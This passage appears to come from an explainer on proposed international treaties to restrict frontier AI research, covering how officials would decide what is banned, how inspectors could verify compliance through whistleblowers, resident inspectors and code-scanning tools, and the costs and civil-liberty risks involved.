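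The draft treaty separates controlled research, which scientists may do under monitoring, from research they may not do at all. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions, and an executive council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement. Officials would decide for everyone which research is allowed, whereas Kosoy's advice leaves researchers to judge their own projects. Each government would have to prevent prohibited work on its territory.

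Even under a ban, somebody doing permitted research would eventually make a prohibited discovery by accident. If reporting it meant admitting to a crime, the researcher might well keep quiet or tell a few friends, and the discovery could spread without officials knowing. A workable ban would need to protect people who report promptly and store what they report securely. Conjecture similarly decided to treat accidental leaks leniently.

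Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign the agreement they propose. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up, so they want nearly every country to join.

### Whether anyone could check

Countries that don't trust one another would want proof that nobody was cheating on an agreement to restrict AI research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how they might get that proof but doesn't decide which research to prohibit.

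Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two large language models, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight top-end AI chips. The treaty draft allows up to 16 such chips outside monitored buildings, so much of this work could happen in places inspectors would not routinely visit. But many ideas that succeed in small tests fail in large models, and a team would need far more chips to check whether an idea works at scale. Inspectors would therefore be more likely to detect this later testing than the original discovery.

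It helps that few people can do this research. Scher estimates thousands or tens of thousands. He also guesses that if the work became a crime, effort would fall to 1% to 10% of its former level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. If progress were proportional to effort, a year's worth of discoveries would then take 10 to 100 years. He calls the figure speculative, and it could be far too optimistic if AI systems take over most of the research. Such systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people, although fewer people would object to monitoring them closely.

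Scher lists 28 possible measures. Some are familiar from other fields:

- Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.
- Inspectors could work full time inside AI companies. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978.
- An AI system could read a company's code and report only signs of prohibited research, so that human inspectors would not see its other secrets.
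- Researchers in permitted but sensitive areas could submit their plans for review before they begin.

The last of these would require researchers to ask Kosoy's question and consider the danger before starting. It would work only for people who declared their projects. To find secret ones, governments would have to rely on spies, informers, interviews and searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand inspections at short notice, but none has ever done so.

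Scher also considers lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable. Suppose 30 of 30,000 researchers were breaking the rules, and officials tested all 30,000 with a lie detector that caught 80% of the guilty and wrongly flagged 10% of the innocent. They would flag 24 offenders and about 3,000 innocent people. Scher suggests using even weak signals, but only as a reason to look further. In this example, that would mean investigating about a tenth of the researchers.

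A government with the right to read researchers' messages and search their offices could easily use those powers against political opponents, and foreign inspectors could steal commercial or military secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge both dangers but argue that unrestricted development creates a greater risk of authoritarian rule, since whoever controls very powerful AI might no longer need anyone's consent. Independent judges and limits on what inspectors may see would help, but a government that wanted to abuse its powers could weaken these safeguards.

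Deciding what the ban should cover is just as difficult. Much alignment research also makes models more useful, as training from human feedback did, so a technical body that applied the ban strictly would stop some of the alignment research that the treaty is supposed to allow time for. If it applied the ban leniently, companies could describe capability research as safety research, and they would have a strong incentive to do so.

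Even if everyone obeyed it, the treaty would also delay, possibly for decades, the medicines and scientific discoveries that better AI systems might bring, though people could keep using existing systems. Scher and colleagues think this delay is worth accepting to avoid even a 10% chance of human extinction. Someone who puts that chance at one in a million would be giving up the same benefits for almost no reduction in risk, and would have good reason to vote against the treaty.
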